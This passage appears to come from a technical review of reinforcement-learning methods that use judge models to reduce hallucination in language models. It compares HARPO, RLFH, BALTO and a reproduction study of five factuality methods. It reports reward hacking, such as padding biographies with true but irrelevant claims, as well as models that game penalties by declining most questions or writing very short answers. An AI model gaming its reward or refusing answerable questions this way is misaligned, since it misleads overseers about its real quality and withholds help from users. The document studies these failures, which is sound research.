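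The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when the generator is rarely wrong. On TruthfulQA, where the model was truthful 89% of the time before training, no gap appeared. A judge of faithfulness can also compare the answer with a source document, which Zhou's judge couldn't do. Training on such a judge's verdicts will probably inflate scores much less than in the math experiment.

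### HARPO's generator

Yu and colleagues used HA-GRM, their judge trained with a span reward, to train generators with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The generators learned from 2,217 summarization prompts, 1,452 questions with a source text and 3,000 creative-writing prompts.

The reward for an answer is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{writing}} & \text{if the judge marks nothing} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\text{marked characters}}{\text{all characters}} & \text{if the judge marks anything} \end{cases}$$

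The judge compares the answer with a reference answer to produce the writing reward $R_{\text{writing}}$. An answer gets this reward only if the judge finds no hallucination in it, so good style can't make up for an unsupported claim.

A simpler method is to average the two rewards. If winning the comparison is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0, a well-written answer that wins with a tenth of its text marked would earn 0.45, almost as much as the 0.5 for a faithful answer that loses. With the gate, the well-written answer earns −0.1 and the faithful one earns 1.

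Whether the judge marks anything in an answer affects the reward more than how much it marks. Any mark lowers the reward by at least one point, while an increase from 2% to 6% of the text lowers it by only another 0.04. If one of four answers is clean and the others have 2%, 4% and 6% of their text marked, the advantages without the writing reward are +1.73, −0.53, −0.58 and −0.62. The share of marked text makes a real difference only when every answer in the group has some. Four answers with 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% marked would get advantages from +1.34 to −1.34. Yu and colleagues didn't train a generator with a fixed penalty for any hallucination, so their results don't show whether the finer penalty helped.

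They also changed the mix of tasks during training. Creative writing made up 95% of the prompts at the start and 5% at the end. The share fell slowly at first, so it averaged about 62%.

#### Results for the 4-billion-parameter model

The table compares HARPO with three other ways of training the same Qwen3 model. The first two columns give the percentage of answers in which HA-GRM found a hallucination. The other two give Arena-Hard scores for creative writing and for difficult general requests.

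| Training | Summaries | Questions with sources | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of both rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

Training on faithfulness alone produced the fewest flagged summaries but roughly halved both Arena-Hard scores. The generator quickly learned to write short, cautious answers, which give the judge less to mark. With training on writing alone, answers kept getting longer and the share of flagged summaries more than tripled.

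HARPO reduced flagged summaries almost as much as training on faithfulness alone, and its writing score was still well above the original model's. About 9 of 831 summaries were flagged with HARPO, compared with about 31 when the rewards were averaged. On questions with sources, the two methods differed by only about three answers out of 2,556. Averaging did slightly better on creative writing and much worse on general requests.

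The order of the tasks explains much of this result:

| Order of tasks | Summaries | Questions with sources | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix throughout | 4.09 | 1.17 | 23.65 |
| Factual tasks first, then creative | 9.64 | 1.72 | 34.30 |
| Creative tasks first, then factual (HARPO) | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 |

The generator did best at whichever task it was trained on last. When the tasks were mixed randomly, training with the gate produced about as many flagged summaries as training with averaged rewards, so the gate can't be the main reason for HARPO's low rate of flagged summaries. When training ended with creative tasks, the generator produced more flagged summaries than the original model, even though the gate was used throughout.

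HARPO also reduced flagged answers and raised writing scores for the other four models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for example, the share of summaries flagged fell from 4.93% to 1.56%. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once.

### The judge that gave the rewards also measured the result

HA-GRM supplied the rewards in HARPO and then counted the hallucinations in the test. Training teaches the generator to avoid what HA-GRM marks as hallucinations, so the count should fall whether or not the answers became more faithful. Yu and colleagues warn about using the same evaluator for both.

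HA-GRM's recall on RAGTruth's summaries was 61%. If its recall is the same on the new summaries, it would flag 61 of every 100 that contain a hallucination and miss 39. HARPO reduced the number of flagged summaries by 85%, which would leave about 9 of the 61. If training had no effect on the 39 that the judge misses, 48 of the original 100 would still contain a hallucination, so the true reduction would be 52% instead of 85%.

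The real figure could be higher or lower. Learning to stay closer to the source might also remove errors that the judge misses. But the generator could replace errors the judge catches with ones it misses, such as inferences stated as facts, which RAGTruth's annotators often overlooked.

The shared evaluator is less of a problem for the model rewarded only for writing style. That model was not trained to avoid HA-GRM's marks, so its high rate of flagged summaries is better evidence that rewarding style alone harms faithfulness.

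The writing scores come from Arena-Hard's own grading procedure, but they aren't fully independent either, because HA-GRM learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard data, and the same benchmark was used to test the generators.

Ma and colleagues avoided this problem with TRM, because GPT-4.1, which had no part in the rewards, checked their generator's answers.

### Feedback on individual words

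HARPO reduces the judge's marks to one number per answer, so GRPO penalizes the correct words along with the false ones. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.8% of the tokens in an average answer to a financial question were hallucinated. Most of the penalty therefore falls on correct text.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a related problem in training that combines several rewards, where credit from the other rewards can outweigh the penalty for an error. To prevent this, the model rereads its answer with and without the information used for one reward, such as the reference answer. That reward then applies mainly to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most.

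#### RLFH

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), an early attempt to reward individual statements within an answer. The generator, trained on 10,000 questions, judges its own answers. It splits each answer into statements, compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia text, and labels it as correct, wrong or unclear, with separate labels for hedged statements. A program then finds each statement in the original answer and places a reward or penalty on the statement's last token.

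The generator also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5, and receives a further reward for informative sentences. Without this reward, it could avoid penalties by declining to answer or saying very little.

Wen and colleagues compared this with giving the same feedback once per sentence or once per answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct facts over three sets of questions, graded by a larger Qwen model.

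| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| One reward per answer | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| One reward per sentence | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| One reward per statement | 66.8 | 68.6 |

Finer feedback improved both models' scores, but part of the gain may come from declining harder questions. The original Qwen model answered 73% of requests for a biography, compared with 65% after training with one reward per answer and 59% with one reward per statement. The evidence of improvement is stronger for Llama on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Llama answered almost all of them, and its average answer had more correct facts (6.2, up from 4.6) and slightly fewer wrong ones.

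Using the generator as its own judge had no clear advantage over using a fixed copy of the original model. The average scores were the same for Qwen, and 68.6 compared with 67.5 for Llama. Wen and colleagues caution that a model that judges itself could learn to approve its own errors.

#### Does later work support it?

BALTO supports feedback on individual words, but only when the total credit equals the total penalty. A judge finds the false claims and picks out the words responsible, such as the wrong percentage in a sentence about revenue. Each token in those words gets an advantage of −1. The tokens in supported claims split the matching credit evenly, and all other tokens get 0. With three wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05. An answer without errors gets no credit, so the generator gains nothing by adding safe facts to it.

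Li, Guo and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several forms of feedback. On RAGTruth, they measured the percentage of answers that had no hallucination and the percentage that contained at least as many claims as the original model's answer.

| Feedback | No hallucination | At least as many claims |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.4 | – |
| Yes or no for the whole answer | 89.8 | 55.6 |
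| Share of supported claims | 92.0 | 73.8 |
| Individual tokens, penalties only | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Individual tokens, fixed credit of 1 | 72.2 | 89.8 |
| Individual tokens, balanced credit (BALTO) | 98.4 | 71.1 |

Finer feedback doesn't necessarily reduce hallucinations. The version with fixed credit, which imitates RLFH's reward, produced more of them than a yes-or-no reward, apparently because the generator gained more by adding claims than it lost by getting some wrong.

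BALTO's lead also depends partly on a shared evaluator, since the same Qwen model supplied the feedback and measured the hallucinations. Two other checks were more independent. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated BALTO's answers on RAGTruth above those of three other trained models in 55–66% of comparisons. On ConFiQA, a set of questions whose answers a program can check, BALTO scored 80.2, compared with 74.4 for the reward based on the share of supported claims. With a 4-billion-parameter generator, this lead was less than a point.

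In another experiment, on financial questions, Li, Guo and colleagues added mistakes to the feedback. When they randomly removed a fifth of the hallucination labels, the share of answers without a hallucination fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When they instead labeled a fifth of the supported tokens as hallucinated, it fell to 76.5%. False alarms may therefore do more harm than misses in this kind of training. Because the mistakes were random, the generator couldn't learn to exploit them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge consistently misses one kind of error.

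### Five methods retrained on one model

Factuality methods are hard to compare because each project uses its own model, data and judge. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five of them. The researchers first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could. FactGRPO is their name for Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance.

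| Method | What its training favors | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with a high share of supported claims | More factual, as published, but won 37.7% of comparisons for helpfulness instead of 51.2% |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences with well-supported claims | The released model gained 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and declining over being wrong | Accuracy rose, but mainly because the released model declined 93% of questions |
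| FactGRPO | Precision, detail and relevance | Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points instead of 21.2 |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit what the model seems to know | Precision rose by 0.3 points instead of 1.2 |

None of the five reproduced completely. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B with every method and tested the resulting models on the same questions. VeriScore, the claim-by-claim checker, graded the long answers, and GPT-4o graded the short ones.

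| Training | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Supported claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Precision on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

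No training method made the model generally more factual. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, two improvements on biographies were statistically significant. FactGRPO's F1 rose by 1.7 points, far less than the published gains. FAITH's precision also rose, but its average biography was only three words long.

#### How the rewards went wrong

FactGRPO's reward counts a supported claim even if it has nothing to do with the question. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That response scored 0.93 for factual precision. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen the same problem in early experiments, when a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes produced a list of facts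 about immigration law. They added the relevance term to prevent this.

These two answers come from a run without the relevance term, but including it changed little. The term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, and the judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

The researchers found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describe this as reward hacking. The reward clearly allows such padding, but the figures don't show that training increased it. All the methods that wrote long answers had irrelevant claims in 36–46% of their biographies, with FactGRPO at the low end. The untrained model's biographies averaged about 1.4 such claims, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO's.

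The other rewards had different faults. KnowRL gives points for format and for declining to answer. In long answers, the model trained with it made more claims than the untrained model but was less precise. FAITH's reward accepts an answer that is only part of the correct one, and its training examples are very short. After supervised fine-tuning, the average biography its model wrote had already shrunk from 274 words to three.

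Reinforcement learning and the other final training stages had little effect in this comparison. Where the researchers tested a method's supervised stage separately, the final stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than 3 points. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had already fallen to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began. The comparison is therefore better evidence of faulty training recipes than of generators learning to exploit a judge.

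#### The choice of evidence and judge

The researchers also regraded the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, and precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and FLAME and FactGRPO moved ahead of it. By comparison, no method that wrote long answers had changed precision on biographies by more than seven points.

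Changing the number of claims expected of a good answer changed F1 by more than ten points. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that each of these choices changed results more than any method did. That is true for most of the long answers but not for TruthfulQA, where the untrained model's accuracy rose five points under the new judge, while FactGRPO had lowered it by 18 points and FAITH by 25.

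The published results show the same sensitivity. Meta reported a precision of 25.9% on biographies for the untrained Llama model, and the reproduction measured 35.8% with the same metric. This 9.9-point difference is almost half the improvement Meta reported.

#### Limits of the comparison

The reproduction of FactGRPO used only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It therefore can't show that Meta's full method fails. The researchers had predicted a small gain before testing, and the 1.1-point gain is about what a tenth of the training might produce.

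The study had to replace missing reward models and data, and it trained each method only once, on one 8-billion-parameter model for the common benchmark. The lack of a significant gain doesn't rule out a small one. None of the five methods uses a judge that, like HA-GRM, learned from human-marked spans, so the study provides little evidence about whether better judges would improve the results.

### Remedies

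#### A different judge for testing

The simplest remedy is to reserve one judge for the final test. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes training with Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and evaluating with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Adding a second judge helps less if both judges make the same mistakes. Zhou had other models grade the generator's wrong math answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of them before the generator was trained and 77% after, and a Llama model accepted 48% before and 57% after, although neither model had taken part in the training. When judges from three model families all had to accept an answer, 55% of wrong answers still passed. Having people label a sample of the trained generator's answers would be a stronger check. HA-GRM's accuracy, for example, is known only for answers by models from 2023, none of which had been trained against it.

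A judge can also work out its own answer before assessing the one under review. In Zhou's experiments, this reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1%. It also prevented the inflation when Zhou trained a generator on this judge's verdicts. The method suits questions with a single answer, but a judge can't check a summary by seeing whether it matches one the judge wrote.

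#### Checks on relevance and length

A relevance filter removes credit for true claims that don't address the question. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the filter lowered precision on general requests by 11–15 points for methods that wrote long answers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the filter were used as a training reward, it would withhold credit from many relevant facts and could make answers too brief.

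Length is easier to control. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that, with several judges, a generator trained on rubrics for medical questions began to write much longer answers. With one judge, answers averaged 2,930 characters. Updating only a small set of added weights reduced the average to 1,058 with practically the same score. A length penalty also kept answers short without lowering the score.

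#### Credit for declining to answer

A generator that doesn't know an answer should be able to say so without losing as much as it would for a false one. But the size of the credit determines how often it will decline. If a correct answer earns $c$, declining earns $d$ and a wrong answer earns $w$, declining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below

$$\frac{d-w}{c-w}$$

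KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more than two-thirds sure. A model that is 60% sure should decline. If declining earned 0 instead, the threshold would be one third. In four of the five KnowRL training runs in the reproduction, the model ended up declining 97–100% of questions. The fifth run avoided this with initial training on examples and a lower learning rate.

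The all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues gives 1 for either declining or answering correctly, so the confidence threshold for answering is 100%. To keep the model useful, they also stopped training if it lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

Accuracy on attempted questions can hide that a model declines to answer too often. On a sample of 500 difficult questions, KnowRL's released model correctly answered 5.7% of those it attempted, up from 2.0% for the model it started from. But it attempted only about 35, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.
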